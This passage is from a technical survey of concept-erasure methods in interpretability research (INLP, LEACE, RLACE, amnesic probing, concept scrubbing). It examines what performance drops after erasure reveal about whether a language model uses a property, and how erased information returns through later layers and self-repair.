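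The decoder needs a value of the property to rebuild the state. Supplying the true value would put the property back. If every input gets the same value instead, the rebuilt state depends only on the code and can't reveal more about the property than the code does. But the state still contains a value for the property. If the fixed value is "male", the network receives every biography in the form it would have if its subject were a man.

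The rebuilt states must also be accurate enough for the later layers to use, and a small average error may not be enough. Simai and colleagues replaced the last-layer states of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, with states rebuilt from 512-number codes, using "non-toxic" as the fixed value. They measured the quality of the generated text by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the unedited model would be choosing among at each step. Perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807, making the text unusable. Rebuilding the states with the property's true values did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error rather than the change of property. A larger code of 2,048 numbers, trained on more token positions, brought perplexity down to 10.9.

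Even after the replacement with the smaller code, new probes predicted whether the original prompt was toxic with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 86.8% on unedited states. Some of this remaining accuracy is unavoidable if the edit must preserve the text's topic, because the topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy.

Simai and colleagues made two reconstructions of each state, one for each value of the property, and added only the difference between them to the original state. The resulting text was nearly normal. This is useful for steering, but the sum still contains the original state, so the erasure guarantee for the code doesn't apply to the sum. If an experiment used the fully rebuilt states to test whether a network needs a property, the drop in performance would include the effect of reconstruction error. The experiment would have to compare that drop with the drop caused by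 rebuilding the states with the property's true values.

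## What damage after erasure shows about what the network uses

In necessity tests such as amnesic probing, a drop in performance after a property is erased counts as evidence that the network uses that property, and no drop counts as evidence that it doesn't. This reasoning has four premises.

1. The edit removed the property.
2. It removed nothing else.
3. Later layers did not rebuild the property from what remained.
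4. Later layers can still process the edited state.

The two conclusions depend on different premises. If the edit also destroyed other information, that loss may have caused a drop in performance, but unchanged performance still shows that the network needed neither the property nor the other information. If part of the property survives the edit, unchanged performance may depend on that part, but a drop still shows that the network was using the part that was removed. The table covers the cases in which one premise is false and the other three hold.

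| False premise | A drop shows use | No drop shows non-use |
|---|---|---|
| The edit removed the property | Holds for the part removed | Fails |
| It removed nothing else | Fails | Holds |
| Later layers did not rebuild it | Holds, but the drop is too small | Fails |
| Later layers can process the edited state | Fails | Holds |

Performance might not drop after erasure even if the network used the property, because a side effect of the edit could improve performance and hide the loss. Whether or not performance drops, the result applies only to the layer and positions edited. For example, erasing a property from the last layer can't show whether earlier layers used it.

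### Amnesic probing

In 2020, Elazar and colleagues ran this test on BERT's last layer, just before the component that predicts words. They used INLP to remove six properties, one at a time, until a linear classifier scored within one percentage point of the majority baseline. BERT's input included the whole sentence, even the word it had to output, so its predictions were about 94% accurate before the edit.

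They added two controls. The first deletes as many directions as INLP did but chooses them at random. The second restores the label by attaching 32 numbers that represent the true label to each erased state and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the damage. All values in the table are percentages except the number of directions. The last three columns give BERT's accuracy at predicting words.

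| Property | Directions | Probe accuracy | Property removed | Random directions removed | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
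| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Coarse part of speech passes both controls. Removing it lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by fewer than 5, and giving the label back restores the accuracy. Phrase boundaries can be read just as clearly, with probe accuracies of 83 to 85% against baselines of about 59%, but removing them doesn't lower word-prediction accuracy when BERT can see the word it has to output. When BERT has to infer masked words, removing phrase starts lowers accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowers it by 1.5.

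The result for dependency labels, which mark roles such as subject and object, is much weaker. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 random directions leaves only 30 and does nearly as much harm as INLP. Returning the labels also restored accuracy to only 73.8%, so INLP must have removed other information too.

The second control is harder to interpret because it retrains the output layer, and retraining alone may repair some damage. Adding labels to unerased states and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, which explains why some figures in the last column exceed 94%. A stricter version would also retrain the output layer on erased states without the label.

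The pattern of errors is further evidence that BERT uses part of speech. When words were masked, removing the coarse tags lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Removing random directions left accuracy at 72.9% for conjunctions and 83.5% for determiners, so deleting just any directions does not explain the confusion between parts of speech.

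Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance across the six properties, with a rank correlation of about 0.09 in magnitude. This is weak evidence, because raw probe accuracy depends heavily on how common the most frequent label is. Ranking the properties in their figures by the probe's gain over the majority baseline instead gives a correlation of 0.77 with the drop in word accuracy. This doesn't show that probes measure importance either, since properties with many labels tend to have low baselines and also make INLP delete more directions. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a readable property may be unimportant.

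### The choice of eraser

INLP often deletes many more directions than linear erasure requires, so some of the damage may come from removing other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties, comparing INLP with LEACE and with mean projection, which deletes the differences between class means. Accuracy before erasure was 94.1%.

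| Property | Eraser | Directions | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
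| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Removing dependency labels lowers BERT's score by 85 points with INLP and by 7 with LEACE. BERT still appears to use all three properties, but the estimated size of the effect depends mostly on the eraser. The kinds of word most affected vary less between erasers. All three did the most damage to conjunctions, determiners and pronouns, though LEACE did none to nouns or verbs.

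For two properties, random removal did more harm than INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link for these properties, but the result is partly due to the control. Deleting 779 random directions from a state with 768 entries deletes the whole state, and deleting 765 leaves almost nothing. INLP's directions are partly redundant. In the version with masked words, removing 738 of them lowered the states' rank by only 425, where rank is the number of independent dimensions the states occupy. A random control with the same number of directions can therefore remove far more than INLP.

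The number of directions INLP needs to remove also varies between runs. For fine part of speech, it needed 585 in the original experiment and 765 in the rerun, a large enough difference to reverse the comparison with random removal.

Collateral damage may not explain all of the difference between INLP and LEACE. LEACE removes only what linear decoders can read, but the network may also use nonlinear traces of the property. INLP deletes hundreds of directions, which may remove some of those traces along with unrelated information. LEACE's 7 points could therefore underestimate the effect, and INLP's 85 probably overestimates it.

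The choice of erasure method can also change which layers appear to use the information. *LEACE* reruns amnesic probing on BERT, removing coarse part of speech from one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered the rank of the states by 360 and still left the tags readable above the baseline, while LEACE lowered the rank by only 17. The damage from INLP was greatest at layer 6, while the damage from LEACE stayed mild until layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. The INLP result would suggest that BERT uses part of speech in its middle layers, and the LEACE result would suggest that it does so near the end.

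The original INLP experiment, by Elazar and colleagues, also found a peak at layer 11, with a loss of 41 points. They subtracted the damage caused by removing random directions, which may explain why their peak differed from that of the later INLP run. Their probes could read part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, so decodability did not indicate where removal would do the most damage.

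### Damage to correlated features

Even a precise eraser can't distinguish a property from other features that tend to accompany it. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that a trained probe uses such features even when they aren't needed to predict the property.

For example, suppose the sign of a state's first entry gives the property, and a classifier does some other task using only the sign of the second entry. Suppose also that the two signs agree in 80% of cases.

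| State | Share | Second entry after deleting the probe's direction | Second entry after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 40% | 0 | 0.4 |
| (3, −1) | 10% | −2 | −1.6 |
| (−1, −1) | 40% | 0 | −0.4 |
| (−3, 1) | 10% | 2 | 1.6 |

A probe could predict the property perfectly from the first entry alone, but INLP trains its probe to find the boundary with the widest gap. With weights $(1,0)$, the nearest states are 1 unit from the boundary. With weights $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, every state is $\sqrt{2}$ away, so the probe uses both entries. Deleting its direction sets the second entry to zero in 80% of cases. The classifier is at chance on those cases, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, even though it never used the property.

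Neither control from amnesic probing would reveal the mistake. In a state with hundreds of entries, deleting a random direction would barely change the second entry, so the random control would show almost no drop in accuracy. Returning the label would restore full accuracy, because wherever the second entry is now zero, its original sign matched the label's. LEACE avoids the false conclusion here because every second entry keeps its sign. But it shrinks most of them from 1 to 0.4, so a test of the classifier's confidence rather than its accuracy would still show an effect.

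Kumar and colleagues prove the general result under conditions that should favour the probe. The property and the task occupy separate entries of the state, and the property's entries alone are enough to classify it perfectly. If the task's entries also predict the property, even if only for the states closest to the boundary, a probe that maximises the distance between the boundary and those states gives weight to the task's entries too. The first round of INLP then mixes the two sets of entries or damages only the task's, and later rounds can't undo this. Enough rounds can reduce the whole state to zero.

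They then tested INLP without these assumptions. They trained classifiers on data in which the property had only one value, so the classifiers could not learn to use it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property to remove was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". When negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. On tweets, removing the author's race or gender with INLP reduced the accuracy of classifiers for sentiment and for mentions of other users to below 60%.

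Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the property to remove was sentence length. By the time accuracy began to fall, INLP had made the classifier depend on length, which it had previously ignored. Changing a sentence's length now shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the edit.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would lead researchers to conclude wrongly in such cases that the network uses the erased information. They count any drop in performance as evidence of use, whereas Elazar and colleagues require a larger drop than removing random directions causes. That requirement guards against damage from running INLP for too many rounds, but not against damage to a correlated feature. Replacing INLP with LEACE eliminates the need for a trained probe, but some loss is still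 unavoidable because the features are correlated in the data.

### When no drop means little

A network that performs well after an edit may still be using information the edit left behind. The models trained to track parity lost little accuracy when Jiang deleted one direction, but lost most of it when he deleted a larger subspace. On larger models, INLP can differ from *LEACE* and from RLACE in the same way. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares how well RLACE and INLP erase information about whether an answer is correct from five language models. In Llama-3B, RLACE lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.941 to 0.479, about chance, but 32 rounds of INLP left it at 0.73. Good performance after INLP would therefore not show that this model doesn't use the information.

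The paper concludes from the RLACE result that the deleted subspace is necessary for detecting correctness. That conclusion is about probes, and testing whether the model itself needs the subspace requires measuring how the deletion affects its answers.

Some edits weaken a direction without deleting it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines one that multiplies each centred state by an invertible matrix $A$. If a probe with weights $w$ reads a property from the original states, a probe with weights $A^{-\top}w$ and a suitable offset gives the same scores on the edited states. Across three models and seven properties, probes averaged 0.893 balanced accuracy before the edit and the same when refitted after it. But the network's later layers keep their old weights, so this edit can change behaviour without removing any information.

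Later layers can also restore information that was completely erased at an earlier layer. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a quantity erased with LEACE became nearly as readable as before within one attention step. A network that recovers the information this quickly may show no drop in performance even if it depends on the erased property.

### States that no input produces

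Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a property an edit removes and how much it changes another property in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They gave BERT sentences with a missing verb, such as "the boy with the keys … the door", and edited the state at the gap to remove the subject's number (singular or plural). Separately trained probes then predicted the number of the subject, "boy", and of the other noun, "keys", which the edit should not affect.

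They call the first measure completeness. For a property with $k$ possible values it is

$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, U),$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the probe's predicted distribution after the edit and $U$ gives every value the same probability. The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Completeness is 1 if the probe is undecided and 0 if it is certain of one value. Their second measure, selectivity, is 1 if the probe's predictions about the other noun stay the same, and falls towards 0 as they change.

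In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, and RLACE scored 0.30 and 0.78. A related method, AlterRep, uses INLP's classifiers to move the state to the opposite value instead of deleting the property. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

The low completeness scores don't prove that the subject's number was still readable, because Canby and colleagues did not refit the probes. A probe trained on ordinary states may give a confident answer for an edited state that resembles none of them. They suggest this explanation themselves, since every English noun in that position has a number. The same problem affects the network, because its later layers were also trained only on ordinary states.

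If a linear reader computes the score $w \cdot h + b$, removing the direction $w$ from $h$ leaves the score $b$ for every input. If $b$ is positive and positive scores mean "plural", the reader treats every subject as plural. The resulting errors show that the network reads grammatical number, but they come from a wrong value rather than from missing information. For a property with many values, the constant that the edit leaves may not correspond to any of them.

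*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses LEACE only to remove symptoms in a disease-detection task, because a patient can lack a symptom. It calls erasure ill-defined for gender and occupation. Linear erasure is well defined for any label, but it is unclear which real input the result should resemble. This is unclear even for symptoms, since LEACE moves the network's average states for patients with and without a symptom to the overall average, not to the average for patients without it.

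When erasure does more damage than the missing information can explain, that is a sign that later layers are not processing the edited states properly. *LEACE* tested this kind of edit on larger models by removing part-of-speech information from the input of every layer. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is, not its context.

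| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* treats these losses as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech, and notes that using SAL alone would have overestimated this reliance. The last column suggests that LEACE also overestimates it in some models. A predictor without part-of-speech information could still use token frequencies, so it need not do worse than 2.66 bits. Pythia 6.9B does much worse, so at least part of its loss must have another cause. The LLaMA results don't have this problem.

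Subtracting too much of a direction can also put the network in states it does not normally reach. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a language model with 160 million parameters at a point in training when it often chose the wrong one of two names. A probe could read from the model's states whether a name had appeared before. If the probe's direction caused the errors, subtracting it should have raised accuracy. Instead, on 300 prompts, subtracting it once lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, a difference of about eight prompts. Subtracting it four times lowered accuracy to 0.230, while subtracting control directions had little effect. The model is sensitive to the direction, but the larger drop is not stronger evidence that the model uses it, because subtracting it four times goes well beyond removing it.

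### Evidence from newer models

The most thorough controls come from work on BERT, a small model from 2018 that the 2025 comparison of erasers still used. Studies of larger models often include only part of the test. *The Confidence Manifold* reports the effect of erasure on probes for models with up to 7 billion parameters, and *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* states that no model generated responses after erasure. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) measures completeness and selectivity in Llama 3 8B, but for edits that set a property to a new value rather than erase it.

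Wang and colleagues estimate, without removing anything, whether small changes along the directions that a probe reads would affect the prediction loss. In Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, they measure how much of the loss gradient lies along those directions, compared with random directions and a control task. They call this measure Concept Energy.

For subject-verb agreement in the smaller model, the probe improved fastest around training step 297, and Concept Energy first peaked around step 357. The model's own accuracy on agreement improved fastest around step 1,414, well after verb number had become readable. Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a network uses a property. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas a necessity test measures the effect of removing the whole property.

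### What a necessity test has to report

Researchers who claim that a network uses a property need to report what else the edit changed, especially features correlated with that property. They also need a control edit that changes the states by the same amount, and removing the same number of directions doesn't ensure this. In BERT's states for masked words, the average cosine between the original and edited states was 0.81 after removing dependency labels by mean projection, but 0.97 after removing the same number of random directions. The random edit changed the states much less, so it would probably do less harm regardless of what the directions contained. A better control would delete random directions until the states had changed as much as they did when the labels were removed.

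It would also help to apply the edit to a network trained so that it can't rely on the property, as Kumar and colleagues recommend. Any drop in accuracy there must be collateral damage. The types of error matter too, because a network that loses part-of-speech information should confuse different kinds of word, not just become less accurate.

To claim that a network does not use a property, researchers must train new probes after the erasure, both linear and nonlinear, at the edited layer and at later ones. An eraser can fit its own data exactly and still fail on new inputs, so *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* uses separate data to fit the eraser, train the new probe and test it. Researchers should also show that their edit lowers performance when applied to a property the network has been shown to use. Otherwise the edit may be too weak to reveal dependence.

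Both claims also need repeated runs and more than one eraser, since the estimated effects in BERT depended mostly on that choice.

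## How erased information returns in later layers

After an eraser makes a property unreadable at one layer, a probe may still be able to read it at a later layer. If so, the data processing inequality implies that the edited layer, taken across all positions, still held at least as much information about the property in some form. The eraser had only hidden the property from some decoders or at some positions.

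### Routes back to a readable form

If an edit erases a property at only one position, attention can restore it from another position. Suppose a researcher erases grammatical number from the state at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are". The state at "keys" still carries the plural, and an attention head in the next layer can copy it to "cabinet".

A linear eraser leaves nonlinear traces even when it edits every position. In the earlier example, the plural states still had a larger spread, and two MLP units made that difference readable to a linear probe.

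Later layers can also compute the property again from the information it depends on. Suppose a model's vocabulary has only four equally common words, two singular and two plural, and each word has its own entry in the state. LEACE removes grammatical number by moving each state along the difference between the singular and plural averages, which has the direction $(1, 1, -1, -1)$.

| Word | State | State after LEACE |
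|---|---|---|
| key | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| door | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (−0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25) |
| keys | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.75, −0.25) |
| doors | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.75) |

Both classes now average $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$, so no linear decoder does better than a constant guess. But the largest entry in each of the four states still identifies the word. An MLP in the next layer can add the amounts by which the first and second entries exceed 0.5. The sum is 0.25 for the singular words and 0 for the plural ones, so a linear probe can read number again.

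An edit that made all the states of a layer jointly independent of number would block all of these routes, because the later layers would receive no information about number. It would also have to make "key" and "keys" indistinguishable.

### Injective language models

Linear erasure probably leaves enough information in a language model's states to determine the erased property. In 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a transformer that processes text from left to right almost surely produces a different state at the last token for every prompt. "Almost surely" means that randomly initialized weights have probability zero of giving two different prompts the same state, and this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state.

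If the map from prompts to last-token states is injective, the last token's state determines the whole prompt and therefore every property of it. Linear erasure of a two-valued property moves states along a single direction, so it can give two prompts the same state only if their original states differ along that direction alone. This is very unlikely because each state has thousands of entries. The theorem covers only unedited networks, so the claim that erasure keeps prompts distinct is plausible but unproven.

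The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and mathematically smooth components, while real networks round their numbers. It doesn't cover BERT, which processes text in both directions. Most importantly, it doesn't establish how hard the prompt is to decode. Two states can differ by too little for any practical decoder to detect, and a layer with fixed weights can perform only the computation it learned in training. Injectivity explains why an erased property can return, but finding out whether it does requires measurement.

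### Probing the layers after an erasure

The researchers who introduced amnesic probing used INLP to remove coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT, then ran the rest of the model and trained new probes at every later layer. When BERT could see the word in question, removing this information from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points. Removing it in the second half of the network lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

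When words were masked, later layers recovered less of the tag information removed from the lower layers. After removal from the second layer, later probes scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, compared with about 32% for always guessing the most common tag. This may be because a visible word largely determines its tag, so any later layer can recover the tag from the word, whereas a masked word's tag has to be inferred from context. INLP also deletes many directions, so some of the lasting loss may come from removing other information along with the tags.

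*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* repeats this kind of test on the model AION-1 using LEACE, which removes only one direction when the property is a single number. AION-1 receives a galaxy as 576 image tokens and nine other tokens, mostly brightness measurements, and processes them in 12 layers. Its final states predict the galaxy's redshift, a proxy for distance. The erased property is spatial extent, measured by how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small aperture.

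The researchers fitted the eraser to the average of all 585 token states after the first layer, then applied it to every token. The table gives the $R^2$ of linear probes trained on the averaged states at each stage. $R^2$ is the share of the variation between new galaxies that a probe predicts, so a probe with an $R^2$ of 0 does no better than always guessing the mean.

| Stage | Extent, unedited | Extent, erased | Redshift, unedited | Redshift, erased |
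|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1, where the edit is | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 |
| After attention in layer 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 |
| After layer 2 | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.836 | 0.817 |
| After layer 6 | 0.934 | 0.918 | 0.890 | 0.852 |
| After layer 12 | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 |

A single attention step made spatial extent almost as readable as it would have been without the erasure. This may be partly because the guarantee covered only the average over tokens, not each token. If one token held a value $s$ and another held $-s$, their average would be zero, but an attention head that gave one token more weight would recover $s$. The study does not establish whether the network recomputes the erased representation or forms a different one.

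The erasure had a lasting effect on redshift. The gap between the edited and unedited runs nearly closed after the attention step, then widened to 0.054 by the end. A control eraser fitted to shuffled labels caused a final loss of only 0.011. Later layers therefore seem to use the restored information less than the original, although the eraser may also have removed something else that correlates with extent.

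This loss is still a poor measure of how much the model relies on spatial extent. When the researchers replaced every image with a compact spot of equal brightness, the $R^2$ of the model's redshift predictions fell from 0.931 to 0.556. The drop was largest for the most extended galaxies, as expected if the model uses their extent, though the replacement also removed other details of the image.

### Regrowth in merged networks

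An erased quantity can return because the weights that produced it are still in place. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, studied this in merged language models. Developers can fine-tune one network separately on two tasks, then add both sets of weight changes to the original network. Let $h^{00}$ be a state of the original, $h^{A0}$ and $h^{0B}$ the corresponding states with one set of changes, and $h^{AB}$ the state with both. The interaction between the changes is

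$$I = h^{AB} - h^{A0} - h^{0B} + h^{00},$$

which is zero if their effects on the state simply add up.

Zhu subtracted $I$ from the merged network's state at one layer, let the later layers run, and measured the interaction again at the end. Zhu did not edit the three other networks. The main experiments used a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers.

| Layer where Zhu erased the interaction | Final size relative to an unedited run |
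|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.99 |
| 14 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.84 |

After erasure at layer 8, the interaction that returned also had nearly the same direction as the original, with a cosine of 0.99. Zhu had predicted that it would regain between 30% and 95% of its size. Erasure changed the state but left both sets of weight changes in the merged network, so each later layer produced some new interaction, which the layers after it carried forward and amplified.

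Erasure in later layers had more effect on the output because too few layers remained to rebuild what was removed. For a merge of a coding model and a safety model, erasure at layers 3 and 8 hardly changed how far the output departed from an additive prediction, while erasure at layers 20 and 25 reduced that departure.

This experiment doesn't measure decodability, because the interaction is a vector that Zhu computes from four networks rather than a property of the text that a probe predicts. Although the interaction grew back, the merged network's edited states never converged with the unedited ones.

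### Self-repair

Deleting a component of a network, such as an attention head, often damages the output less than the component's own contribution would suggest. Later components change their outputs, which makes up for part of the loss. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported this for whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLPs lowered the score of the most likely next token.

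In 2024, Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair more systematically and found that it was incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt. One partial cause was the normalisation step before the output layer, which divides the state by its size. A deletion can shrink the state, so dividing by the smaller size enlarges everything that remains. This effect explained at most about 30% of the repair. Another cause was a small set of late neurons that normally counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when the head is deleted. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism.

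Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components oppose an earlier component in every normal run, in proportion to its signal. In their view, deleting the earlier component only ends this opposition and doesn't trigger any new compensation.

Deleting a component is not enough to distinguish this account from one in which a backup switches on. Suppose an earlier component, the core, adds 6 points to the correct answer's score. One kind of later component always subtracts a third of the core's contribution. Another kind does nothing until the core's signal is nearly gone, then adds 2 points. Deleting the core raises the later component's contribution by 2 points in both cases, from -2 to 0 in the first and from 0 to 2 in the second.

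| Core's signal | Core's contribution | Constant opposition | Total | Backup that switches on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Half | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Deleting the core lowers the total by 4 points in both cases. Halving its signal lowers the total by 2 points if the opposition is constant and by 3 if there is a backup. A necessity test that deletes the core measures its true net effect in a normal run if the opposition is constant, but understates its role if there is a backup, because the core was responsible for all 6 points.

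Ahmad and colleagues ran the experiment with intermediate strengths. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in one attribute. In each model, one or two neurons formed a core that accounted for more than half of the verdict. If a core neuron's activation is $a$ for one statement and $a'$ for its partner, they set it to

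$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the model runs normally, at $\lambda = 0$ the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has its partner's value. For each later unit $r$, they measured how much it contributed to the correct verdict at each strength and fitted a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

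The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and a negative slope $\gamma_r$ means the unit opposes the core.

Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Straight lines fitted at $\lambda = 1$, $0$ and $-1$ predicted the contributions at $\pm 0.5$ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A backup that switches on should instead give a flat line with a bend. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the units checked for it.

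The usual way to delete a neuron, setting its activation to zero, changes it by a different amount on the same scale for each prompt, which may explain why earlier studies found self-repair so noisy. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for one statement and 2 for its partner. Setting it to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -3$, far past $\lambda = 0$, where the difference between the two statements is removed. For another pair, zero activation might be close to $\lambda = 0$.

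These results are good evidence that constant opposition exists and can look like a response to damage, but they don't establish that it explains all self-repair. The models did only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsity. The fit at intermediate strengths rules out a sharp bend there but not every smooth curve. Ahmad and colleagues also tested a circuit in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had used to study backup heads. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven opposed the deleted signal.

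*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that layers oppose each other in normal runs. In five of seven model families, the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream tends to point partly against the one the previous layer added. The average cosine between the two is about −0.2, and layers further apart show no such opposition. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down, the opposition changed roughly in proportion.

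When Patrawala and colleagues removed the earlier layer's contribution completely, the next layer often added a vector pointing the same way as the one removed. If the next layer had only stopped opposing that contribution, it would have added nothing in that direction. The straight-line law allows this result if $\mathrm{own}_r$ is positive, meaning that the next layer also produces some of the same content from other inputs. But they caution that a separate repair mechanism might be responsible, and that a full removal puts the model in states it doesn't normally reach. They also found no consistent opposition between adjacent layers in GPT-2, so such opposition can't explain the self-repair that others observed there.

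In self-repair, the network's output recovers, but the erased property may not become readable again. A property can also become readable again without the output recovering, as the partial loss of redshift information suggests. Zhu also treats the regrowth in merged networks as distinct from self-repair, because it was nearly complete after early erasure and came from computations that the edit had not touched. It is an open question how much of this regrowth known repair mechanisms could explain.

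### Erasing at every layer

If a property can return after any layer, a researcher can erase it at each one. *LEACE* introduces this procedure as concept scrubbing, which fits a separate LEACE eraser for each layer. Earlier experiments applied INLP to one layer at a time, because INLP deletes so many directions that using it throughout a network would turn the output into gibberish.

1. Convert a large sample of labelled text into the states that enter the first layer.
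2. Fit an eraser to these states and apply it to them.
3. Run the edited states through the layer to obtain the input of the next one.
4. Fit a new eraser to that input, apply it, and continue through the last layer.

The order in which erasers are fitted matters because an edit at one layer changes the class averages at the next. Suppose the averages for singular and plural differ by $(1, 0)$ at the second layer's input, and the second layer adds $(0, 1)$ to that difference by recomputing number from a nonlinear trace. In an unedited run, the difference at the third layer is then $(1, 1)$, and an eraser fitted on that run would delete that direction. If an earlier edit has already removed $(1, 0)$, the difference at the third layer is only $(0, 1)$. No multiple of $(1, 1)$ cancels this, so number would remain readable. An eraser fitted after the earlier edit would remove $(0, 1)$.

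Scrubbing is also practical for large models. Fitting an eraser requires only averages and covariances, which a program can update as it processes text. In the *LEACE* experiments, about 4 million tokens were enough to fit the erasers for each model. Storing these tokens' states between layers took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing the states each time avoids the storage, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

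The model can still use some information about an erased property. The algorithm edits each layer's input but not the last layer's output, so a property that returns in the last layer can still affect the prediction. Nonlinear traces also survive each edit, and a layer can use them before the next edit. Finally, the guarantee covers only the labels used to fit the eraser. An eraser for part of speech hides each token's own tag, but the state at "cabinet" may also hold the previous word's tag.

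The prediction losses given earlier for LLaMA and Pythia come from this procedure. In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part of speech raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, a cruder eraser that ignores correlations between entries of the state. SAL also lacks LEACE's constant term, so it can shift the average state as well as remove differences between classes. These changes can add up over dozens of layers.

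Even with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, which scored 2.66. One of the three was the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, which scored 2.79. Since missing information alone can't explain such losses, the models must be giving very low probabilities to tokens that do occur. A token given a probability of 1% adds 6.6 bits to the total loss, and one given 0.01% adds 13.3. The models probably make these errors because their later layers process the edited states incorrectly. Sequential fitting adapts each eraser to the earlier edits, but the network's weights still suit unedited text, so the errors can build up from layer to layer.

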